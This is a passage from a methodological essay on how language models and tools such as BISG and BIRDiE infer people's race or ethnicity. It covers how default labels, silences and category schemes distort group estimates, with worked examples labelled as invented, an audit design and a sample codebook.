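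Leaving owners unlabelled by default could cause the same problem in the hypothetical study of 10,000 business owners. Suppose reporters mention ethnicity mostly in stories about owners who overcame hardship. A model that labels only those owners would make minority businesses look more troubled than they are, even if every label is correct. This is an inference from the voter results, which concern names, not articles.

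### Why probabilities don't restore the gap

An obvious remedy is to keep the probabilities and skip the hard labels. The weighted estimator counts each person partly in every group. If $p_{ig}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $Y_i$ is the outcome, the group's estimated average is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \frac{\sum_i p_{ig} Y_i}{\sum_i p_{ig}}.$$

In the two-surname example, everyone with the first surname counts as 0.6 of a White person and 0.4 of a Black person. The estimated share of Democrats is 46.5% for White people and 55.3% for Black people, a gap of only 8.8 points. The true gap is 53 points, and hard labels gave 21.2. The new estimate is even less accurate because both averages now draw on all 200 people. A method can therefore compare groups badly even when it counts them well, as these probabilities do in giving the correct totals of 80 White and 120 Black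 people.

The same contrast appeared in North Carolina. Pyethnicity's probabilities put the Black share of the sample at 24.7%, almost exactly right. But weighting by probability understated the gap in Democratic registration by 58% to 81%, depending on the tool.

Dong and colleagues are more optimistic and recommend probabilities over hard labels where possible. They found that weighting by the commercial file's probabilities reproduced the pattern of turnout by race and income seen in self-reports. The two findings are compatible, because weighting gives the right answer if people with the same surname and address have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. Turnout may come fairly close to meeting this condition, but party registration does not, because Black and White neighbours who share a surname often belong to different parties.

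### How BIRDiE recovers a gap

McCartan and colleagues designed a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) for the situation in which weighting fails. The two-surname example shows the idea. Let $w$ and $b$ be the unknown percentages of White and Black people who are Democrats. The researcher knows the racial mix of each surname and the share of its bearers who are Democrats, which gives two equations:

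$$0.6w + 0.4b = 41.2, \qquad 0.2w + 0.8b = 62.4.$$

The only solution is $w = 20$ and $b = 73$, the true figures. The researcher has recovered the whole gap without learning any individual's race.

Real data are noisy and contain thousands of surnames, so BIRDiE refines its estimates repeatedly. It first uses BISG's probabilities to estimate how common the outcome is in each racial group. It then uses those estimates to revise each person's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. In the example, someone with the first surname starts with a 40% probability of being Black. If that person is a Democrat, the final probability is $0.4 \times 73 / 41.2$, or about 71%.

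The equations work only if $w$ and $b$ are the same for both surnames. BIRDiE therefore assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes surname as an instrument for race, meaning it is related to the outcome only through race and the other predictors of race. BIRDiE also needs probabilities that are accurate for the population under study.

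The estimated gap depends heavily on this assumption. Surname averages of 41.2% and 62.4% fit a true gap of 53 points if race determines the outcome and surname adds nothing, but they fit a gap of 8.8 points equally well if surname determines the outcome and race adds nothing. BIRDiE gives the first answer and weighting gives the second, and we can't tell from the averages alone which is right.

BIRDiE's assumption seems to have been close enough to true for party registration in North Carolina. Its estimates ranged from 54.1 to 55.8 points, and the true figure was 52.9. Pipal and colleagues also checked whether, among voters of the same race in the same county, those with surnames more typical of Black people were more likely to be Democrats. They found no such association, but surnames varied too little within each race for this to be a strong test.

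BIRDiE was less dependable when the researchers let registration rates differ between counties. The estimate fell as low as 40.9 points with probabilities based on surnames alone, but stayed within 2.3 points of the truth with neighbourhood data. A researcher without self-reports can still compare the estimates from different versions of a method, and a wide spread is a useful warning. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, since the versions can share the same wrong assumption.

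More accurate individual labels did not improve the estimates of party registration. When Pipal and colleagues combined BISG's probabilities with Gemini's answers, the share of voters whose most probable race was correct rose from 74.1% to 79.4%. BIRDiE's error on party registration rose from 2.0 points to 5.4, though this change was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason the estimates did not improve is that Gemini and BISG both use the surname, so the combination counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident.

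### Errors that follow income

In the examples so far, the mislabelled people have been typical of their race. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, showed that the people BISG mislabels are far from typical. They compared BISG's labels with voters' self-reports in Florida and North Carolina, using each voter's surname, party and census tract (an area of a few thousand people).

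BISG mislabelled about half of Black voters in tracts where the median income was between $50,000 and $60,000, and nearly all of them in the richest tracts. Because the surname Johnson is common among both Black and White Americans, BISG relies on the neighbourhood to classify people who have it. It labels a Black lawyer called Johnson as White in a rich, mostly White suburb, but as Black in a poorer, mostly Black district. As a result, the people it labels Black disproportionately live in poorer places.

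Default labels can exaggerate an income gap between groups. In North Carolina, the median tract income was $62,002 for White voters and $48,435 for Black voters, based on self-reported race. Using BISG's labels instead left the White figure almost unchanged but lowered the Black figure to $41,193, which widened the gap by more than half.

The effect on turnout in the 2016 election was larger still. Using self-reported race, turnout was 62.9% for White people and 58.6% for Black people, a gap of about 4 points. Using BISG's labels, it was 69.1% and 38.7%, a gap of about 30 points. Much of this increase comes from how Argyle and Barber calculated turnout. They divided the number of voters with each label by the Census Bureau's estimate of eligible citizens in that group. BISG had labelled many Black voters as White, but the estimate of eligible Black citizens stayed the same, so Black turnout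 appeared much lower. Researchers can avoid this particular error by taking both numbers from the same labelled file.

Argyle and Barber reduced the problem with a second model that adjusts BISG's probabilities using age, sex, party and neighbourhood data. They trained it on Florida voters and tested it in North Carolina, where it raised estimated Black turnout to 55.5% but moved the estimated median income for Asian voters further from the truth.

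Errors can also vary with traits other than income. Argyle and Barber point out that women more often change their surnames when they marry, which makes minority women particularly hard to classify. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared their stated identities with the output of four gender tools and four tools for race and ethnicity. Pipal and colleagues report that in this survey, mistakes about race were most common for Black and Filipino scholars, and that the best gender tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women.

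Such patterns affect studies of who gets cited or promoted. If a tool misses Chinese women more often than Chinese men, a comparison of men and women will partly compare scholars from different countries. Lockhart and colleagues tested older tools, not language models, so the error rates they found may not apply to current models. Their general finding still applies, because Haiku's errors and omissions were also related to age.

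### Outcomes tied to place

Language models may avoid some of BISG's neighbourhood problem because they rely more on first names and less on addresses. In October 2026, Dasanaike tested this by estimating gaps between White voters and each of three minority groups in Florida and North Carolina on three outcomes. Two of these were closely tied to geography: whether a voter's postal area had an above-median income, and whether the person voted frequently, meaning in half or more of the general elections from 2012 to 2018. The third outcome was registration as a Democrat. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true gaps, in percentage points.

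| Method | Frequent voting | Living in a richer area | Registered Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, hard labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

Gemini's labels were closest to the truth on both geographic outcomes, and BIRDiE was closer on party. In Florida, the true gap between the shares of White and Black voters living in a richer area was 28.6 points. BISG underestimated it at 12.4 and BIRDiE overestimated it at 40.0, while Gemini's labels gave 24.1.

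BIRDiE overshot because its assumption fails for this outcome. BISG treats living in a mostly Black area as evidence that someone is Black, but residents of these areas, including White residents, tend to be poorer. BIRDiE attributes that difference between places to race. Dasanaike ran BIRDiE without geography in the outcome model, so this is not a test of the method at its best. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* describes two remedies. One lets outcomes vary by place while sharing information between places, and the other uses surname-only probabilities, which give noisier estimates. The county results from Pipal and colleagues suggest that the first remedy needs informative probabilities to work well.

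Language models weakened the link between neighbourhood and error for only some voters. Among Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, Gemini's tendency to label people in richer postal areas White was about half as strong as BISG's, but in Florida it was slightly stronger. Gemini did not generally improve results for Hispanic voters. Hispanic voters with names that sound White tend to live in richer areas, so even a tool that ignores addresses would make more mistakes there.

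Dasanaike found that BISG shrank the income gap in North Carolina, but Argyle and Barber found that it widened the gap. One likely reason is that Dasanaike's version of BISG used whole counties, which contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods, while Argyle and Barber used census tracts. Labels based on tracts follow neighbourhood income much more closely, so the people labelled Black are poorer than Black voters in general. The studies also used different income measures and samples, which could explain some of the disagreement.

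Dasanaike, like Pipal and colleagues, found that hard labels from language models understate the gap in party registration between Black and White voters, and that BIRDiE comes closer. In Dasanaike's study, Gemini 3 Flash understated the gap by 27% in Florida and 31% in North Carolina, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash understated it by 51% in the North Carolina sample of Pipal and colleagues. The newer model may be better, but it also received each voter's county, and Dasanaike's sample contained nobody from outside the four main groups. BIRDiE overstated the gap by 3 points in North Carolina and 10 in Florida.

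A researcher would not detect mistakes of this size from ordinary error bars. Dasanaike trained a small classifier on Gemini's labels and used its probabilities to randomly assign a race to every voter, 500 times over. The variation between these 500 sets gave a confidence interval for each gap. The intervals contained the true gap for only 5 of 12 comparisons on the geographic outcomes and none of the 6 on party registration. They were narrow because the sets differed only in their random draws and all shared the same systematic errors in the classifier's probabilities.

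## How to test for a default

Dasanaike could tell that the confidence intervals missed the true gaps only because voters in Florida and North Carolina state their own race when they register. Most labelling projects have no such record, so researchers have to collect known answers for a smaller sample and compare the model's labels with them before labelling the full dataset.

### An audit of the business-owner study

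The sociologist with 10,000 newspaper articles would begin by writing down which people the study covers and which categories it uses. "Entrepreneurs" is too vague to have a correct racial mix, so the sociologist could define the population as "owners of US businesses that opened after 2020 and appeared in a local newspaper". The categories also need rules for borderline cases, such as whether a Lebanese American owner counts as White and what to record for someone who gives two answers, because otherwise two people could correctly give the same owner different labels.

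Next, the sociologist draws a random sample of, say, 1,000 articles and collects two reference answers for each. The owner describes her ethnicity in her own words and then chooses from the list. Trained readers record only what the article supports, and may answer "not stated". Karen Miller might call herself White while the readers record "not stated". A model that writes "White" then matches Miller's own answer, even though the article doesn't support it. An audit that used only self-reports would count the guess as correct.

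The model then labels a copy of each article with names, quotations in dialect and all other identity cues removed. The right answer for every copy is "not stated", so any group label is a default. The sociologist should run the copies both with "not stated" as an option, to measure how often the model guesses when it doesn't have to, and without it, to find which group the model falls back on. The sociologist should also repeat each run and record the model version, prompt and settings, since GPT-5.4 mini's labels for the same voters changed drastically with its reasoning setting.

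The sociologist then adds the cues back one at a time, either by changing only the owner's name, as Törnberg did with speakers, or by adding a sentence that states the owner's ethnicity. Each time, the sociologist checks whether the model's other labels also change, such as whether the business is "struggling". One version should add an irrelevant detail, like the zodiac signs in the persona tests by Schäfer and colleagues, to measure how much the labels shift after any change to the text.

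Finally, the model labels the original articles. The sociologist tabulates its labels against the owners' self-reports, then calculates each group's share and the study's final estimate, once from the labels and once from the self-reports.

### What overall accuracy leaves out

The table below is a confusion matrix for the 1,000 owners. All its figures are invented.

| Owner's own answer | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian | No usable label | Total |
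|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 820 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 850 |
| Black | 40 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 60 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Asian | 3 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 2 | 40 |

The model labelled 968 owners and got 908 right, an accuracy of 94%. But it labelled two thirds of the Black owners White and only a fifth of them Black. These errors have little effect on overall accuracy because Black owners are only 6% of the sample. Labelling everyone White would have scored 85%. The average of the four groups' success rates is 71%, which is a better warning, but only the row for Black owners shows what the problem is.

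The 94% also leaves out the owners without a usable label, who make up 12% of Black owners but only 2% of White owners.

The last step of the audit is to work out how the labelling errors change the finding. Suppose banks rejected 30% of the Black owners and 10% of everyone else, and that mislabelled owners were rejected at the same rates as the rest of their groups. The gap between Black and White owners, calculated from the labels, would then be about 13 points instead of 20. The Black rejection rate would also be based on just 17 people, 5 of them White.

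A correct total is not enough either. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested whether models' labels preserve the quantities that researchers report. Three open models of about 7 billion parameters labelled tweets for hate speech, political stance and four other features. In the hate-speech test, human annotators classed 43.0% of the 500 tweets as hateful, and so did one of the models, Zephyr. But Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

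If $p$ is the true share of hateful tweets, the share that a model reports is

$$\hat{p} = p\,(1 - \text{FBR}) + (1 - p)\,\text{FAR}.$$

Zephyr's two kinds of error cancel when 43% of tweets are hateful. With the same error rates, its estimate would be 33% for a collection where 20% of tweets were hateful and 51% for one where 60% were, so a real difference of 40 points would shrink to 18. Similarly, if a model mislabelled equal numbers of White owners as Black and Black owners as White, the Black total would be right, but any comparison between the groups would still be wrong.

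Kotte attributes such errors to social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that sounds more acceptable. The errors went in different directions. Zephyr tended not to label tweets offensive, while Mistral labelled 75.2% of the hate-speech sample hateful. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5% expressed opposition, but the three models found opposition in 28% to 44%. Mistral's figure ranged from 37% to 54% depending on the prompt's wording, so a researcher could change the finding substantially by accident. The three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. They are also much smaller than the models most researchers now use, so their error rates may not apply to those models, although the formula still does.

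Kotte recommends checking 50 to 100 hand-labelled cases, with each category represented, before labelling the rest. A sample of that size is large enough to catch a gross failure but too small to measure errors in a small group. If the check included 25 Black owners and the model labelled 5 of them correctly, its true success rate for Black owners could plausibly be from 9% to 39%.

### Matching the test to the default

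Each of the four defaults can escape a test that works well for another.

| Default | Test that detects it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Default label | Articles that leave ethnicity open, with "not stated" as an option | Accuracy against self-reports, because guessing the majority is usually right |
| Default silence | Articles that do state ethnicity, comparing how often each group gets a blank | Accuracy among labelled cases, because it ignores the blanks |
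| Default scheme | People who describe themselves in their own words, including some whom the list leaves out | A confusion matrix that uses the same list for its rows and columns |
| Default viewpoint | Ratings from several groups of readers, kept separate | Accuracy against a single "correct" rating for each text |

To test for a default scheme, researchers can also pair an open question with a factual one, as in the test on cross-border communities, to find out whether the model lacks a category or just doesn't use it. To test for a default viewpoint, they should compare the model with individual raters or with equal numbers of raters from each group, so that averaging doesn't create a gap.

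### Scoring the words that mark a group

A confusion matrix requires a fixed set of labels. If a model writes a short profile of each owner instead, a researcher can look for words it uses more for one group than another. The marked-words method that Cheng and colleagues used for their imaginary characters relies on a statistic from *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008).

Monroe and colleagues explain why simpler counts mislead, using speeches about abortion by Democrats and Republicans. Ranking words by the raw difference in how often each party used them puts very common words such as "the" and "to" at the top. Ranking by ratios favours rare words. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times those of Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants, even though "April" has no obvious connection to either party.

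Their solution is to divide the difference by its uncertainty. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the number of times a word appears in two sets of texts, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the total number of words in each. Let $\alpha$ be the word's count in a background collection of $\alpha_0$ words, for which Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset. The difference in log-odds is

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_1+\alpha}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha} - \log\frac{y_2+\alpha}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha},$$

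and the score is approximately

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_1+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{y_2+\alpha}}}.$$

A word counts as distinctive of the first set if $z$ exceeds 1.96. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, applies this test to profiles of Somali American and White owners, with 10,000 words in each set and in the background.

| Word | Somali American profiles | White profiles | Background | $\delta$ | $z$ |
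|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 540 | 500 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| heritage | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| Mogadishu | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.2 |

Only "heritage" passes the test, although "the" has the largest raw difference and "Mogadishu" has the largest ratio. "Mogadishu" never appears in the White profiles, so its ratio would be infinite without the background count.

For groups defined by two traits, Cheng and colleagues kept only words that distinguished the group on both traits. For example, a word typical of Black women had to distinguish them from White people and also from men. A text classifier and a second statistical measure identified many of the same words, so the results don't depend on this one formula.

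Some words will still exceed the threshold by chance. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and no real difference between the sets, up to about 50 could do so. To guard against this, Tan and colleagues' study of essay feedback reported only words that were significant for more than one model. How a prompt signals identity also affects the result. According to *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, models used fewer stereotyped words when the prompt gave a name instead of a group label, or took the form of an interview.

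A researcher could look for the unmarked group, instead of choosing it in advance, by comparing profiles of owners with no stated ethnicity against equally large sets of profiles for each group, including White owners. The group whose profiles have the fewest distinctive words is the most likely default, although a model may also write generic text about a group it has little information about.

### When a swap test finds nothing

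Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, give a reason to doubt that a model treats groups equally just because changing a name doesn't change its output. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

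They also asked Llama to guess each user's race. It identified 99.4% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only about 15% from dialect, 5% to 12% from first names, and under 2% from earlier conversations. It labelled nearly all the Black users it missed as White. A test that swaps a typically White name for a typically Black one would therefore change little for this model and miss the default, because the model usually assumes the user is White with either name.

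Llama is a small, older model. Gemini 3 Flash made much better use of names when it labelled Florida voters, although it was given their full names and counties. An auditor can check whether a model infers the intended group by asking it to guess the person's group from the same prompt, as Tonneau and colleagues did. The guess may not reflect what influences the model's advice, but in their tests Llama's guess of the person's race predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal.

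The main experiment tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. For each request, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one, then correlated these changes across requests. The changes from different lists of Black names correlated at about 0.99. Names and plain statements correlated at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. For a given cue, the changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98, so the changes depended more on the type of cue than on the group it signalled.

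The correlations are harder to interpret for two reasons. Names and plain statements both appeared in a bracketed note at the start of the prompt, so some of their agreement may come from the shared format. Correlations also ignore constant differences. If a model advised every Black user to ask for $5,000 less than a White user with the same request, the correlation would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no racial gap, while dialect and plain statements often produced one. On identical requests for legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and White users with others.

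Cues also carry information that has nothing to do with race. The earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompt by about five school grades, and reading level affected the advice independently. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users produce and controlling for whatever else they convey. For the business-owner study, suitable cues would be those that reporters include, such as names, birthplaces and churches.

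### Tests with defaults of their own

Stating everyone's race outright avoids weak cues but creates a different problem. Many tests insert words such as "Black", "Asian" or "White" into a template like "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" and check whether a model interprets the sentence differently. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) used three sets of templates to test how models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families, among others, classified sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Taken at face value, the results suggest a bias *against* White people, since models tended to misclassify sentences about them as negative more often than sentences about most other groups.

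Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is real hostility. They suggest that models handle phrases like "a White cartoonist" badly because writers seldom mention that someone is White. If so, this omission in the training text distorts the test for bias. They did not test this explanation. Doing so would require training a model on text that states everyone's race equally often.

Some of the templates allow a simpler explanation. One is "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage", and white supremacists use the phrase "White heritage", so a negative reading of the White version might be justified. The job descriptions avoid this problem because their wording is neutral, and the distortion there was smaller but still present. The excess of negative readings was close to zero for the OPT, Llama 3 and Mistral models, but every model still classified the White versions as positive less often than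 average.

Kohankhaki and colleagues propose testing "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO". This comparison can test for a default, because a model that assumes the CEO is White should treat the two phrases alike. The test isn't conclusive, since "a CEO" covers a mixture of people, but it needs only one extra prompt per template.

Summary scores can mislead even when the templates are sound. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, had six models fill blanks in 12,000 Reddit posts, choosing ten times per post between two groups, such as Black and White. If a model makes the stereotyped choice $X$ times out of ten, its score is $|X-5|/5$. Choosing by coin toss gives an average score of about 0.25, so a score well above zero can reflect chance alone. A model that always chose the stereotype and one that always rejected it would both score 1. The score also leaves out refusals, which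 could hide default silence. Sun acknowledges these limits and says the scores measure how lopsided the choices are, not prejudice.

An audit's own categories can also contain defaults. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, asked three older GPT models about entrepreneurs, scientists and weddings from eight "racial" groups and scored how positive the answers were. They acknowledge that their list mixes US census groups such as African American and Latino with regional labels such as "Asian" and "Middle Eastern", and with one country's Indigenous peoples. The list also uses "European" for White. A model asked for an entrepreneur "from the European community" is unlikely to name a White one from Ohio, and could correctly name a Black one from Paris.

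Their results were weak. A small overall difference between groups ($p = 0.042$) disappeared when they analysed ranks instead of raw scores ($p = 0.145$). They asked each model each question only once. The scoring also couldn't separate a negative view of a people from an accurate account of their dispossession, so answers about Indigenous Australians might score low because they describe a grim history.

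### Where no official record exists

Checking a model's labels requires a record of people's true categories, which some states decline to keep. On 15 November 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. According to *Ethnic-based statistics*, a page from the national statistics office, INSEE, the Council's commentary added that defining an "ethno-racial classification" in advance would be unconstitutional. A researcher in France who asked a model to sort named people into White, Black and Arab could therefore face a legal problem.

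The restriction is narrower than many people assume. Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques*, a government explainer, counts names, geographic origin and previous nationality as objective data, and notes that researchers may ask about people's sense of belonging. CCME's *Un rapport consensuel sur les statistiques ethniques* quotes François Héran, who chaired an official committee on measuring diversity, as saying that the law permits the use of ethnic data by exception, under strict conditions.

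Since 2025 the French census has also asked where people's parents were born. It records the *département* (an administrative district) or foreign country, according to an opinion from the data-protection authority, CNIL (2023). The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace* (2026) reports that about 80% of people answered this optional question in its first year. It also reports that unions and anti-racism groups have called the question dangerous and urged people to skip it.

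Parents' birthplace is a poor substitute for ethnicity. A woman whose grandparents came from Algeria may have parents who were both born in Marseille, while the child of European settlers may have parents who were both born in Algiers. A fifth of people also don't answer, and they may differ from the rest, which would distort an audit much as Claude Haiku's "Unknown" answers distorted the age gap among voters.

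A researcher in any country, including France, can test for default labels and default silence without recording anybody's ethnicity. The right label for an article about a baker is "not stated" if the article contains no identity cues, whatever the baker's background, and the researcher chooses the background of an invented baker. But the researcher can't check a group's share of a real dataset, or a gap between groups, unless enough people agree to describe themselves.

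Even good self-reports can be the wrong standard. In a note on measuring diversity, Brouard and Tiberj point out that someone may not feel "noir" (Black) or "maghrébin" (North African) and still be perceived that way every day. One argument in a debate on ethnic statistics at the French statistical society (SFdS, 2009) was that researchers who sort people by surname take the position of someone who discriminates, so they measure perceived origin. When a language model labels people by name, its labels also measure perceived origin.

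The choice of standard therefore depends on the study. In a study of whether bank staff reject applicants they take to be North African, the model's labels should match what staff would perceive. For counting North African owners, it is better to compare the labels with the owners' own answers. A baker who calls herself simply French could count as North African in the first study but not in the second.

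To measure perception, a researcher can ask several people from different backgrounds to read each article and say whom they picture, then keep all their answers rather than reduce them to one. But human readers have defaults too. If nine out of ten picture Karen Miller as White, a model that writes "White" will match nine of the ten answers, even though the article never mentions her race.

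## Whether a model should guess, decline or follow a given scheme

An audit can reveal a default, but what the model should write beside Karen Miller's name depends on how the sociologist will use the labels. In a study of how newspapers describe business owners, the model should record the category given in each article and decline to guess if there is none. In a study of how many owners are Black, the model's guesses can be useful, as long as people check a random sample of them and the sociologist uses the errors they find to correct the total.

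### Guessing and declining

A guess usually does less damage if the model returns a probability for each group instead of a single label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B give probabilities for the categories of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. Wang and Li then estimated how the categories varied, for example between left-leaning and centrist news outlets, once from the probabilities and once from the most probable category alone. The probabilities gave the smaller error in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset without correction, but in all nine after a correction based on hand-coded texts.

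The probabilities were therefore informative even when they were inaccurate. When a model labelled news sentences as factual, more human coders generally agreed with the labels that had a higher probability. A probability of 0.55 that Miller is White could be wrong and still show that her label is doubtful. However, none of these tasks involved ethnicity, and the sociologist can't check a figure like 0.55 against the article.

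The alternative is to let the model answer "not stated", which prevents unsupported labels. But the people it skips can differ from those it labels, as they did among North Carolina voters. If only 1,500 of the 10,000 articles mention ethnicity, the dataset also shrinks to those 1,500 owners, and the sociologist would have to survey the others to learn about them.

### Rewriting a vague instruction

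"Give the person's ethnicity" lets the model choose the categories, the amount of evidence it needs and what to do when there is none. A codebook, the set of rules that human coders follow, settles these points in advance. An entry for the study of business owners could read:

- **Task:** Record the race or ethnicity that the article gives for the owner. The business is in the United States.
- **Categories:** American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian; Black; Hispanic; Middle Eastern or North African; Pacific Islander; White; another group, in the article's words.
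- **Multiple membership:** Record every category that the article supports, without choosing a main one.
- **Evidence:** Copy the exact words that state the owner's group or ancestry. A name, dialect, birthplace or neighbourhood is not enough.
- **Detail:** Keep the article's own term beside the category.
- **Not stated:** Use this if the article contains no such words. Apply the same standard to White owners as to everyone else.

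The table applies the entry to five invented articles.

| What the article says about the owner | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karen Miller, 43, sells bread in Ohio | Not stated | None |
| She "learned to bake from her Norwegian grandparents" | White | "her Norwegian grandparents" |
| She grew up in Mogadishu | Not stated | None |
| He has "a Black father and a Korean mother" | Black; Asian | The quoted phrase |
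| She is "a Lebanese American baker" | Middle Eastern or North African | "Lebanese American" |

Requiring a quotation should remove most default labels, because a short program can check whether the quoted words appear in the article. A model could still quote a real but irrelevant sentence, so someone has to read a sample of the quotations. The equal standard of evidence reduces default silence, since the owner with Norwegian grandparents now gets a label. The list of categories replaces the model's default scheme with one the sociologist has chosen and can defend. For articles from São Paulo, these would be the Brazilian census categories: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (Indigenous).

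The entry can't add information that reporters leave out. If they mention race mostly for Black owners, the column will show the same imbalance even if the model follows every rule. The entry also can't remove a default viewpoint, because no quotation can establish whether an article is offensive.

Models might not follow a given scheme, either. Wang and Li cite a 2026 study by Halterman and Keith in which models departed from a codebook's definitions even when their labels looked plausible. Models still give some American answers to factual questions when the country is named, so the sociologist would have to repeat the audit with the new instruction.

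When a model writes profiles of the owners, it is harder to justify labelling the dominant group as explicitly as others. To be consistent, the model would have to mention either everyone's race or nobody's. Mentioning everyone's could draw extra attention to identity, since even the word "White" prompted some extra talk of it in the comments on school essays. If race has nothing to do with the profile, it is better to leave it out for everyone.

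### Rules with defaults of their own

The closest test of such rules is *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (Tran, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which used three older models and a more subjective task. In the study, 334 people from ten countries and territories described their own ethnicity. The models rated how much historical oppression each person's group had faced in that country or territory, from 1 (little or none) to 5 (severe). Trained student researchers had agreed on a reference rating for each description.

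One version of the prompt gave only the scale, and another added questions to work through step by step. A third added six rules. For example, the models had to judge a group by its history in the named country, and could give a 4 or 5 only for long-term exclusion from several areas of life, such as housing and voting. The table shows the percentage of ratings that exactly matched the reference.

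| Model | Scale only | Step-by-step questions | Six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | 35.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.1 | 53.6 | 57.5 |

The rules clearly helped two of the models, while the step-by-step questions helped none. Part of the gain may come from shared conventions, because the same team wrote the rules and produced the reference ratings. The models' correlation with the reference ratings was 0.86 for Brazil but only 0.52 for Algeria, where they often gave a high oppression score to people who called themselves "algérien" or "Arabo-musulman", although both terms describe the majority.

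The third rule is itself a default. If someone gives only a national label, such as "Canadian", the model must assume that the person belongs to the country's dominant racial or ethnic group. A Black woman who calls herself Canadian would therefore get the rating for white Canadians. Under the fourth rule, the model should lean towards the marginalised side of mixed ancestry. Tran and colleagues explain this with the "one-drop rule", under which US law classified anyone with African ancestry as Black. They apply the fourth rule to Brazil too, although they acknowledge that the one-drop doctrine was specific to the United States and that Brazilians of mixed ancestry may be in a less marginalised category depending on their appearance.

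Written rules have an advantage over a model's unstated defaults, because a reader who disagrees with a rule can delete it, rerun the study and see how much the results change.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

Attempts to remove a default can overcorrect. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, and Google suspended the generator's ability to create pictures of people. Varying race is reasonable for "a person", because the prompt leaves race open, but wrong for a German soldier in 1943, whose likely race is known from history. A later Gemini image generator did the opposite and produced almost only people classified as White. The slightly higher hireability ratings for Black names may also be an overcorrection.

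Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the soldiers result from a wider mistake of treating every distinction between groups as unfair. US law, for example, can require an employer that bans headwear to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignores religion would get this wrong. Yet of 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed, 32 were based on treating groups identically.

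One fairness test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had nearly perfect scores on popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on this one. Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. Some models reversed correct factual answers, such as which sex was overrepresented in an occupation.

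The answers in four of the eight sets depend on values and are open to dispute. In one set, the correct answers favour more effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those answers wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose. The factual sets are enough to support the main argument that identical treatment can be inaccurate.

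The problem persists in at least one newer model. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the value-based questions. On the recruitment questions, Luna recognised 76.8% of the cases that called for different treatment, but 4.8% after it was asked in a follow-up message to "ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes".

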